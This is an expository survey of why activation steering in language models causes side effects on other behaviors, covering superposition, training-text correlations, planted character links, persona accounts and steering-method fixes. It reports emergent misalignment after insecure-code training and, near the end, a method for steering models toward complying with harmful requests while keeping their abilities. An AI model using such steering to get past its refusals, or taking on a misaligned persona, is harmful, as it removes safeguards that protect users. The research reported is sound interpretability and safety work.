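The typical cosine similarity between two random directions in a space of d dimensions is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Each entry of a random vector of length 1 has an average square of 1/d, so the product of entries from two such vectors has an average square of 1/d². The dot product adds up d of these products, so its average square is 1/d and its typical size is 1/√d.

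Many small overlaps can add up. If 100 other concepts are each active with a strength of 1, their contributions to the readout of B have random signs and partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number. That total is about 10/64, or 0.16, which is enough to blur the readout of a concept whose own strength is 1.

But steering a single concept adds only one such term, so B would typically move by 1.6% as much as A, too little for most experiments to detect. When Ong and colleagues steered along random directions, scores moved by only about 0.007 points, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect.

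Cosine similarities between behavior vectors can be far larger than 0.016, the typical chance value in 4,096 dimensions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) describes correcting only pairs of Big Five vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is 32 times that value. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, also found substantial dependence between such vectors in two model families. Testing many pairs doesn't explain values this large. The 67 behaviors of Ong and colleagues form 2,211 pairs, and if their directions were random in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.055. A typical chance overlap of 0.5 would require a space with only four dimensions.

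Crowding also doesn't force a model to accept larger overlaps, because a model can in principle keep typical overlaps near 1/64 however many concepts it stores. The toy networks of Liu and colleagues came close to the best possible arrangement for their more frequent features. Rarer features had larger overlaps once the total number of features exceeded about half the square of the width, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. A model might have that many features, but warmth and brevity are unlikely to be among the rare ones.

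A better defense is that behavior vectors don't spread evenly over the whole space. If they all lay in a region with 100 dimensions, chance overlaps of 0.1 would be normal. But their being in that region would need an explanation, and a shortage of dimensions in the model as a whole isn't an obvious one. The behaviors might share some meaning, or researchers might have built all the vectors from similar prompts.

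Some researchers find hardly any overlap between trait directions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B, found by regression on activations from characters with known trait scores, are nearly orthogonal. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three sets of traits in three model families. Vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers–Briggs types were nearly orthogonal, while those for an improvised list of traits overlapped substantially, and the choice of list mattered more than the choice of model. If crowding caused the large overlaps, it should affect any reasonable list of traits in the same model. Crowding more plausibly explains weak, scattered spillover than the strong links that worry developers.

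### Four concepts in generated sentences

To test whether unrelated concepts also affect each other, researchers need text whose concepts they know and can keep independent. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated such text with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences from random choices. Each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The researchers generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The labels were independent by default, but the researchers could correlate two of them, such as "positive" and "science", to any degree by selecting more sentences with both.

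They ran the sentences through two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. The concepts looked well separated on correlational measures. Probes for one concept nearly always classified it correctly and did no better than chance on the others. Most SAE features predicted a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe usually needed about ten of them to get close to its best performance.

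The researchers then steered the model using the SAE feature most correlated with each label, setting that feature to five times its highest activation in the training sentences. A probe at the model's final layer measured how the log odds of every label changed. The log odds of the intended label generally rose, but those of labels for other concepts changed too. When the researchers instead chose features by their estimated effect on the probe, all the effects became larger and slightly less selective, so a poor choice of feature does not seem to explain the changes in other concepts' labels.

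Mueller and colleagues define two scores for this. If S_ij is the change in label j when they steer the feature for label i, then

selectivity of feature i = |S_ii| / Σ |S_ij|

independence of label i = |S_ii| / Σ |S_ji|

with both sums running over all labels j that belong to other concepts. A selective feature affects little besides its own label, while an independent label responds to little besides its own feature. The scores have no upper limit. At 1, the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones together.

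| SAE type | Correlation in SAE training data | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
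| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

These are averages over features or labels. A feature for "positive" can affect eight labels of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.29 means its average unintended effect is 43% of the intended one. Even the best average in the table, 0.84, corresponds to 15%. The most selective single feature scored 1.29.

Chance overlap should be much smaller, typically 0.044 in Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and 0.021 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304. If crowding caused the entanglement, steering should also be cleaner in Gemma, but Gemma scores higher in only five of the table's twelve comparisons between the models.

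Chance could still explain these numbers, because the scores are ratios. Each concept is spread over many features, so a single feature may match the readout of its own concept poorly. If its cosine similarity with that readout is only 0.1, a chance similarity of 0.044 with another concept's readout produces a side effect 44% as large as the intended one. The low scores may therefore result as much from weak control of the intended concept as from strong links with the others.

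### Effects that add up without being selective

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features are disjoint, meaning that steering two at once changes a label by the sum of the changes from steering each alone. The features were almost perfectly disjoint, as the predicted sums accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the actual changes for every type of SAE in the table.

Two features are disjoint if steering one doesn't change the effect of steering the other, but disjoint features can still be unselective. Suppose steering "positive" raises the positive label by 1 and the science label by 0.4, while steering "science" raises science by 1 and positive by 0.3. If steering both raises positive by 1.3 and science by 1.4, the effects add up exactly, so the features are disjoint even though each one moves both labels.

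The first-order account predicts this kind of additivity whatever the source of the spillover, so the result doesn't favor crowding over shared meaning or learned inference. The results for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of sentences, are more informative. These autoencoders and the probe both work at the final layer, so there is little or no computation between them that could infer one concept from another. Their average selectivity was still only 0.29 to 0.50. This spillover must come from an overlap between the feature's direction and the probe's, which could reflect crowding, shared meaning or an impure feature.

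### What the models had already learned

Voice, tense, sentiment and domain are unrelated in the generated sentences, but they are correlated in the ordinary text that Pythia and Gemma were trained on. In that text, news is often about disasters, scientific writing tends to use the passive, and most stories are in the past tense. A model trained on it would likely learn to link sentiment with domain, and testing the model on balanced sentences does not remove that link.

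The controlled correlations don't help with this problem, because Mueller and colleagues varied them only in the SAEs' training data and left the models unchanged. Increasing the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 raised six of the twelve scores in the table and lowered the other six. This suggests that the SAE training data was not the main source of the spillover, which could still have come from either crowding or pretraining.

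The two explanations predict different changes in the labels. If the links come from pretraining, steering toward science should make the passive voice more likely, and steering toward news should lower sentiment. If they come from crowding, the direction of each effect should be unrelated to patterns in ordinary text. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could count how often these labels occur together in it and compare the counts with the effects of steering.

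## The case that correlations in training text shape the geometry

Crowding forces some directions in a model to overlap, and a third position holds that the training text determines which ones. A network with too little room to give every concept its own direction loses the least information by storing together concepts that tend to occur together. On this view, the overlap results from both compression and correlations in the text.

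On this view, steering a model toward warmth could also make it more agreeable because the two traits are correlated in the training text, yet a model with more room to represent them separately might not show this effect. Such overlap should track how often the concepts appear together in the text and recur across training runs, whereas chance overlap should do neither. It should also shrink when the model has more room, and researchers should be able to create it by changing the text, which would not be expected if the overlap came from the concepts' meanings.

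### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features, f₁ and f₂, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, is above 0. A linear network has to compress them into one number, h, and then reconstruct both. The best it can do is to store their sum, scaled so that the direction has length 1:

h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

reconstruction of either feature = h/√2 = (f₁ + f₂)/2

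The network returns the average of the two features for both of them. Its error on the first is f₁ − (f₁ + f₂)/2, or (f₁ − f₂)/2. The variance of f₁ − f₂ is 2 − 2ρ, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so for each feature

error variance = (1 − ρ)/2

At ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.1 per feature, or 0.2 in total. A network that stored only f₁, but perfectly, would have a total error of 1, or 0.36 if it predicted f₂ from f₁. If the features were uncorrelated, sharing would also give a total error of 1, no better than storing f₁ alone.

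Steering this network means adding some amount α to h, which raises both reconstructions by α/√2. Because h has only one dimension, no steering vector can move one feature without the other. This entanglement has a real cause in the data, but a second dimension would remove it by letting the network store each feature separately and reconstruct both without error.

Compression also differs from the rational inference discussed earlier in that it can turn a weak correlation into strong spillover. Learning that f₁ is one unit higher justifies raising the estimate of f₂ by ρ, which is 0.8 units here. But steering that raises the compressed network's reconstruction of f₁ by one unit also raises that of f₂ by one unit. The same would happen at ρ = 0.1, because the best single direction is the same for any positive correlation.

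### Ten thousand words in a few hundred dimensions

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the same trade-off in real text. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into passages of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on 1.6 million of these lists. Every feature is a word, so the researchers know exactly which features exist and how often any two occur together, which nobody knows for a language model.

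To reconstruct a word, the network adds together the word's own signal, interference from the other words in the passage, and a constant, then applies a ReLU. Much of the interference helped the reconstruction, whereas in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues it was noise that the ReLU had to filter out.

The word "Beatles", for example, is too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the word's variation, because related words raised its readout. The reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

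The network still needed its filter, a negative constant and the ReLU, to avoid reconstructing "Beatles" when only related words appeared. The filter makes words harder to recognize in unusual contexts. "Christmas" on its own got a reconstruction of only 0.2 instead of the correct 1, and words like "December" had to supply the rest.

The months of the year are an example of co-occurrence in text shaping geometry. Months that are close in the year share passages more often than distant ones, so January appears with February and December more often than with August. When researchers plotted the two main dimensions of the raw month data, the months formed a circle, and the directions that an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions learned for the months also formed a circle. "Christmas" lay near December, so a mention of December raised the readout for "Christmas". When a passage named all twelve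 months, their contributions to that readout nearly canceled.

Prieto and colleagues didn't steer these networks, but adding the direction for "December" would raise "Christmas" for the same reason that the word "December" does. The overlap in these networks clearly comes from the training text.

### When the overlap disappears

To test how this structure depends on the number of dimensions, the researchers made artificial data with twelve features correlated in a circle, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference, as in the toy networks of the crowding account. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension and the features no longer formed a circle.

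Results were less uniform on real text, where words formed clear clusters by topic at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. Some groups of words also separated at fewer dimensions than others, with the months becoming nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals were still arranged in order. A model can therefore have enough room for some groups of related concepts but not others, so a shortage elsewhere doesn't prove that two particular behaviors had to share space.

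Even words with hardly any representation of their own, for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variation, lay in sensible clusters. In the 200-dimensional network, for example, medical terms were near one another, as were astronomy terms, although many were still hard to reconstruct individually. If a language model stores uncommon behaviors this way, a steering vector for one of them would mostly push along its neighbors' directions.

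Meaningful arrangements can also arise without compression, however. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. No two cities occurred together more often than others in its data, yet the network arranged them like a map. A linear probe accounted for 98% of the variation in the coordinates of cities it had not seen (R² = 0.98). The network arranged the cities this way because the task required their coordinates. If a language model similarly computes with a quantity such as pleasantness, emotion words would keep their arrangement however much space the model had.

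### Why a model with room might still compress

An account based on compression has to explain why a language model with thousands of dimensions would let a few dozen everyday scales overlap.

One possible reason is weight decay, a common training rule that penalizes large weights, because features that share a direction need smaller weights. In the two-feature example, the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to 1 if the features share a dimension and to 2 if each has its own. If training minimizes the error plus c times this total, a network with two dimensions available stops storing the difference f₁ − f₂ when c reaches 2(1 − ρ), but stores the sum f₁ + f₂ until c reaches 2(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.8, these limits are 0.4 and 3.6. Between them, the second dimension stays empty and steering moves both features equally, even though the network has room to separate them. At c = 0.2,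 the network uses both dimensions, but the feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, whereas two uncorrelated features would stay orthogonal.

The autoencoders behaved in line with this. In the network with 800 dimensions, where topic clusters had weakened, adding weight decay brought them back.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay also reduces the number of dimensions that image classifiers use (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2026). Their networks had 384 dimensions in which to distinguish ten kinds of image. As the researchers increased weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6.

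This reply makes the compression account harder to test by counting a model's dimensions, because the account then depends on how many of them the model uses. It also leaves open whether the weight decay in ordinary language model training is strong enough to merge two behaviors that the model often needs to distinguish.

### Whether the same overlaps recur

If text statistics determine which directions overlap, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. They trained the networks under three conditions. In the first, the inputs were independent, and in the second, each class tended to occur with one partner. In the third, which they call global correlation, the classes formed a circle and neighbors tended to occur together.

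For each condition, the researchers trained ten networks and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes in each network. They then correlated these similarities between networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same pairs of classes overlapped to the same relative degree in both networks.

| Classes | Dimensions | Independent inputs | Paired inputs | Global correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
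| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

With independent inputs, the crowding was the same but the arrangement was mostly accidental, whereas global correlation produced nearly the same arrangement every time. As a result, adversarial inputs designed to fool one network were more likely to fool another. In networks with seven classes and two dimensions, they did so 5% of the time after training on independent inputs and 98% of the time under global correlation.

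Co-occurrence alone doesn't predict whether two behaviors will overlap or stay separate. In these networks, two paired classes ended up at right angles, whereas words that occurred together in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues moved closer. The difference probably comes from the task. An autoencoder can use one word as evidence for another, but a classifier that has to identify which of two classes is stronger loses accuracy if it blends them. A language model faces both demands. It benefits from predicting that a warm speaker is agreeable, but it must also distinguish the two traits when a character is warm but stubborn.

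Image classifiers showed similarly repeatable patterns. Across four sets of images, the correlation between networks trained from different starts was between 0.80 and 0.99, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to be closer. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers started from a model pretrained on 14 million images. Accuracy was close to 100% in those runs, the classes were about equally far apart, and their order varied at random between runs. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the earlier pattern reflected which classes the networks confused. If behaviors in language models work the same way, some overlaps could disappear in models that have learned to distinguish the behaviors well.

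### Overlaps that look arbitrary

Different models can also share overlaps between features with no obvious connection in meaning. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, using sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each. They had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of every feature. They kept a pair of features if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.4, their descriptions had little to do with each other, and the pair had a close counterpart in the other model. This left 459,229 pairs. One recurring example linked locations with data types in programming languages.

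Two other language models judged whether each pair could be indirectly connected, such as by a common setting or a cause. At least one of them found a plausible connection for only 27.7% of the pairs. In another test, a judge model compared a strongly overlapping pair with a weakly overlapping pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It picked the strongly overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The overlaps are therefore only weakly related to meaning.

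The judges also rejected a link between Beethoven and frustration, which Gong and colleagues think might come from biographies that describe his deafness and suffering. Training text could contain many such regularities that are useless to a reader but still help a model predict words. This would explain why models share overlaps that look arbitrary. Alternatively, some of the descriptions may be wrong, since sparse autoencoder features are often hard to describe in a phrase, and the features may be related in ways that their descriptions don't reveal.

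Steering the small models along one feature made words belonging to an apparently unrelated feature more likely, and the effect was stronger when the two directions overlapped more. The evidence for this effect in larger models is weaker. Gong and colleagues started prompts for Llama and Gemma models with snippets of text that activated the overlapping features in both small models. They then counted how often words of the target type, such as place names, appeared among the model's thirty most likely next words. For locations in Llama-3.1-70B, this happened in 28.2% of cases, compared with 24.5% for random snippets. For scientific terms in Gemma-2-9B, the difference was only a quarter of a percentage point.

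For the three types of word with the clearest reported results, the gain over random snippets in the larger models was at most 6 points. For numbers, snippets from weakly overlapping features worked slightly better in two of the three models. Other types of word showed no clear transfer. Models thus seem to share some overlaps that look accidental, but these explain little of what a larger model does.

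### Planting a correlation

All these studies compare models with existing text or artificial data. Hahm and colleagues instead gave language models new correlations and measured the spillover. Besides Ducky, the rubber duck who discourages friendships, they invented Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer, an alien who studies quantum mechanics and wants to subjugate humanity.

For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents in genres such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the words, as in a model's original training. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only the source behavior. For Acaciawl, these were questions about favorite animals, all answered with owls. Finally, they asked the models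 ten questions about the target behavior, such as their favorite tree, and sampled ten answers to each.

The target behavior appeared in 0% of answers with either the documents or the fine-tuning alone, and in 23% to 93% with both, depending on the model and the character. The fine-tuning data never mentioned trees, friendships or conquest, so the connection must have come from the documents.

The effect was also fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on a different behavior, such as a love of cats or an interest in chemistry, the target behavior appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning on the matching source behavior. This is weaker evidence for Acaciawl, whose documents may have taught the exception directly. The instructions for writing them included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal to the owl also prefers another tree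 to the acacia. The instructions for Ducky contained no such rule, and the highest rate after fine-tuning on a different behavior was 4%.

The link could also pass through a third behavior. Hahm and colleagues added documents that connected a love of acacias with a love of Gumi, a city in South Korea, without mentioning owls. A check of the complete collection found no document that described owls and Gumi as preferences of the same character. After fine-tuning on owls alone, the model named Gumi as its favorite city every time. The rates for the corresponding chains were 71% for Quanquer and 64% for Ducky.

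Chains like this limit what researchers can learn by counting how often two behaviors occur together in training text. The count would be zero for owls and Gumi. To find the source of a spillover, researchers would also have to look at behaviors that connect the two, and there may be very many.

### Steering before and after the documents

The same links appeared without fine-tuning the model on the source behavior. The table gives the share of Qwen's answers that displayed the second behavior in each pair after training on the documents. In the last column, the researchers reversed the roles by fine-tuning on the second behavior and measuring the first.

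| Character | Prompting for the source behavior | Steering, best setting | Steering with overlap removed, best setting | Fine-tuning in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | 56% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Quanquer | 47% | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| Ducky | 45% | 70% | 60% | 0% |

Hahm and colleagues computed a steering vector for the source behavior from answers with and without it, then tried the vector at all 32 layers and a range of strengths. The table gives the best result, and each setting had only ten answers, so 60% means six of them. The exact figures are therefore uncertain and probably too high. But when they ran the same kind of search on the model before it had seen the documents, with a vector computed from that model, the target behavior never appeared, so the effect came from the documents.

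The researchers also computed a vector for the target behavior and removed its component from the source vector. This made the two vectors orthogonal but hardly changed the spillover. So a correlation in text caused spillover, but apparently not through the kind of overlap Prieto and colleagues describe. The link could instead be in the later layers or in the source vector itself, which the researchers computed after the documents had connected the two behaviors. Adding the owl vector from the original model to the trained one would help decide between these explanations, because that vector can't contain anything about Acaciawl.

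In the reverse direction for Ducky, fine-tuning the model to discourage friendships never made it talk like a rubber duck, even though the documents connected the two behaviors in both directions. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning answers may have trained the duck manner away because they were written in an ordinary style. Spillover can therefore be asymmetric because of the examples researchers use to bring out a behavior, even when the correlation itself is symmetric.

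### A link that is true of the text and false of the world

People who like owls have no known tendency to like acacias, but the two were connected in the documents, and a model that hadn't learned this pattern would have predicted the text less well. The correlation between the concepts exists only in text, and that origin gives a developer no reason to keep it.

Like the halo effect, this weakens the argument that a model ought to preserve every association in its training text. Fiction, for example, may pair scientific genius with coldness more often than the two occur together in life. Spillover from such an association would be as systematic and repeatable as spillover from a true one, so we can't use those properties to tell whether an association is true.

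The planted links were unusually concentrated, since about half of all the words in the training mixture came from documents about the character. In an ordinary corpus, many texts show one behavior without the other, which can weaken a connection between the two. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether comparable links form in realistic training at large scale.

They did stop the target behavior from appearing by first training the model to assign lower probability to answers that displayed it. Fine-tuning on the source behavior then produced that behavior in at least 98% of answers and the target behavior in none. This method requires knowing the target behavior in advance. It also may not have removed the link, since a model trained never to name the acacia won't name it even if fine-tuning it to love owls still pushes it toward that answer.

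### Characters as the connection

Persona accounts, such as the one by Marks and colleagues, explain why a love of owls would bring out a love of acacias in a model's own answers, even though the documents were about Ducky. They hold that a model learns many characters from text and that training or steering changes which one it plays. Two behaviors are then connected because the same character has both. The documents had no visible effect at first because the model had learned about Ducky but wasn't playing that character.

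The chain from owls to Gumi is harder to explain this way, because no document described a character with both preferences. But the added documents stated the second link as a general rule about anyone who loves acacias, and a model playing Acaciawl could apply that rule to that character.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, the effect of training on insecure code described earlier. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on insecure code and had a judge model score the alignment of their answers to open questions on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores fell by 26 to 51 points. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9, while a copy trained on secure code scored 93.6. Earlier researchers had found a feature that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering it strengthens or weakens the misalignment.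 A persona account would predict this if the insecure code led the model to play such a character.

Costa and Vicente argue that a change of character is only part of the explanation. They asked the models to answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 different people. If training had changed only the model's usual character, the model should have played the others much as before. Instead, the share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent.

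The misaligned models also didn't answer like villains when they weren't playing a role. The models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models gave both low ratings when playing a toxic character. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. That damage could cause side effects even if the behaviors were not connected in the training text.

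## The case that the steering method is at fault

The explanations so far attribute the connection between two behaviors to the model or its training text, but the steering vector could also be the cause. A model could store and use warmth and agreeableness separately, while the vector an engineer adds pushes on both. In that case, a better steering method should reduce the spillover without any change to the model.

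Steering may cause some side effects itself. Researchers have blamed the examples used to build the vector, the way engineers measure angles between vectors, and pushing activations along a straight line. But steering can't cause every side effect, because in the study of style words by Cho and colleagues, prompts that asked for conciseness made answers seem less expert without any steering vector.

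### Contrast sets that differ in more than the behavior

Suppose an activation is the sum of contributions from a behavior A, a style S and everything else:

h = f_A w_A + f_S w_S + rest

As before, f is how active something is and w is the direction that stores it. In the contrast set, A is present in every positive example and absent from every negative one. The style, perhaps an informal tone, occurs in 80% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones. If the rest balances out, the difference of means is

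v_A = w_A + (0.8 − 0.3) w_S = w_A + 0.5 w_S

If the later layers pass everything on unchanged, steering with strength α changes the readout of B by α (r_B · w_A + 0.5 r_B · w_S). If the model represents A and B independently, the first term is zero and all the spillover comes from the style. A larger contrast set gives a more precise estimate of the 0.5 but doesn't reduce it. The engineer can reduce it by balancing the style across the two sides of the set, but only for styles they thought of.

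One of Braun's results fits this account. Braun compared steering vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviors. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. They may have shared a component for the behavior and differed in what each type of prompt added, or several directions may produce the same behavior. Braun compared only their effects on the intended behavior, so we don't know whether side effects also varied with the prompts, as they should if the vectors were impure.

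### Splitting a vector into its parts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) decomposed several vectors to find out what a difference of means contains. One contrast set paired biomedical questions and answers with general ones, and another paired unsafe answers with safe ones. The researchers matched each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch and kept all the individual differences instead of averaging them immediately.

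They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences. The autoencoder reconstructs each difference as a sum of a few directions with positive weights, so each direction is a candidate component of the original vector. A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers to label each direction's effect. After further judging, they removed directions that were irrelevant, unclear or redundant.

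In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the biomedical vector split into directions for cell signaling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The vector for unsafe text contained directions for several kinds of harm, but also one for calling a request illegal or unethical, which is nearly the opposite of unsafe text.

To measure purity, the researchers steered the model on 128 general instructions and had a judge name the most prominent concept that steering had added to each answer. They then turned these names into vectors with a text embedding model. The purity score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors, so it is high if steering adds similar concepts to every answer. Averaged over two contrast sets, two models and two layers, the score was 0.23 for the differences of means and 0.40 for their parts.

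Some of this gain comes from the filtering. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, reached a similar 0.41 with the same filtering, so the gain doesn't depend on using a sparse autoencoder.

In one of the eight cases, the original vector scored higher than the average of its parts, 0.504 against 0.438. That vector was meant to represent unsafe text in general, but it mostly produced talk of cyberattacks. Narrow vectors therefore score higher, whether or not they change other behaviors. A vector that made every answer both warm and agreeable could also score well, because the judge might give the same description each time. Disease and cell signaling are both parts of biomedicine, so separating them doesn't remove an unrelated concept.

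Hiramatsu and colleagues also found that the parts had clearly distinguishable effects. But distinguishable effects can still share a component, as they did when Mueller and colleagues steered sparse autoencoder features.

### Angles that training leaves open

Engineers usually judge whether two concepts are separate by the cosine similarity of their directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that this can be misleading. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because one word can't undergo both changes.

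Separable concepts can have overlapping directions because of how a model chooses its next word. It takes the dot product of its final activation λ with a vector γ(y) for each possible word y, and turns the results into probabilities:

P(y | text) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

If every word vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the transpose of A's inverse, the dot products between word vectors and activations stay the same. The model therefore makes the same predictions, but the angles between word vectors can change. For example, suppose the direction for language is (1, 0) and the one for gender is (0, 1). The matrix A = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]] leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into (0.5, 1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.45.

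In the new coordinates, adding (1, 0) to the activation raises language by 1 and gender by 0.5. Adding (1, −0.5) raises language by 1 and leaves gender unchanged, because (1, −0.5) · (0.5, 1) = 0. The spillover in this example comes from changing a concept with the same direction used to read it.

Park and colleagues therefore propose a causal inner product, a replacement for the dot product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal by definition. In the notation of Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, with C for the matrix, it is

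⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance of the word vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations go together. Multiplying the word vectors by C^(−1/2) makes ordinary dot products agree with this one. The operation is a form of whitening, like the rescaling that Kozlowski and colleagues tried on their semantic axes. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to measure how separable concepts are in multilingual models.

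The formula is based on the assumption that if a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues note that separable concepts may well be correlated in ordinary text. Drawing words from the vocabulary instead is meant to keep those correlations out of the measure.

Park and colleagues also prove that a pair of texts differing in one concept, and in no other concept that can vary independently of it, would give the right steering direction without any special inner product. Such pairs are hard to find in practice, which is the same problem as impure contrast sets.

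### Orthogonality that comes too easily

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. It tested this by applying code from a follow-up by Park's group to new categories of words. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point away from it. Arbitrary collections of words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", also gave nearly orthogonal directions, as did word vectors from an untrained model.

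If a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, so any invented classification of the words passes the test. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, but in a large space the remaining overlaps are small. Near-orthogonality after whitening is therefore weak evidence that a model separates two concepts. The method also needs pairs of single words that differ in the concept, and it's unclear which pair would work for sycophancy.

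Acharya and colleagues tested whether the directions in C matter for transferring concepts from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, alignment with whitening beat alignment without it in 50.3% of comparisons. With a fake matrix that had the same variances but random directions, the figure was 51.0%, so the real directions gave no measurable advantage. Transfer between languages is a different task, so this result doesn't refute the causal inner product as a guide to steering. Only a comparison with measured spillover can show whether whitened angles predict it better than ordinary ones.

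Crowding also limits how much changing the inner product can help. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* points out that no inner product can make three independent concepts orthogonal in two dimensions.

### Steering with the least damage

An engineer could also accept that directions overlap and look for the push that disturbs everything else least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do this with a method called COAST. It starts from an activation h and a target direction d, both scaled to length 1. It then searches for a new activation x, also of length 1, that has a chosen cosine similarity with d and the smallest possible value of

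damage = (x − h)ᵀ M (x − h)

If M were the average of f fᵀ over the directions f of all other concepts, the damage would be the average squared change in their readouts. Nobody has a complete list of those directions, so Nguyen and colleagues use the average of h hᵀ over activations from ordinary text, known as the second-moment matrix. If each activation is a sum of concept directions f_i with strengths c_i, this matrix is approximately

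M = Σ E[c_i²] f_i f_iᵀ + Σ E[c_i c_j] f_i f_jᵀ

where E is the average over the text and the second sum covers all pairs of different concepts. The first sum depends on where the model stores each concept and how strongly the text activates it, while the second depends on which concepts are active together. Nguyen and colleagues consider the second sum an advantage, because real concepts do occur together. But as a result, M mixes the geometry of storage with the statistics of text.

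A small example shows why this matters for spillover. Suppose a model stores two concepts at right angles, each with an average squared strength of 1, and the average product of their strengths is 0.8. Raising the first by 1 and changing the second by b gives

damage = 1 + 1.6b + b²

Plain steering has b = 0 and a damage of 1. If we ignore the rule about length, the damage is smallest at b = −0.8, where it is 0.36. Minimizing the damage would therefore push the second concept down, creating spillover between concepts that the model had stored separately. Without the sum over pairs, the best choice would be b = 0.

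The researchers steered four models toward complying with harmful requests and measured general ability on six short benchmarks, including grade-school math and science questions. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition. COAST's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane.

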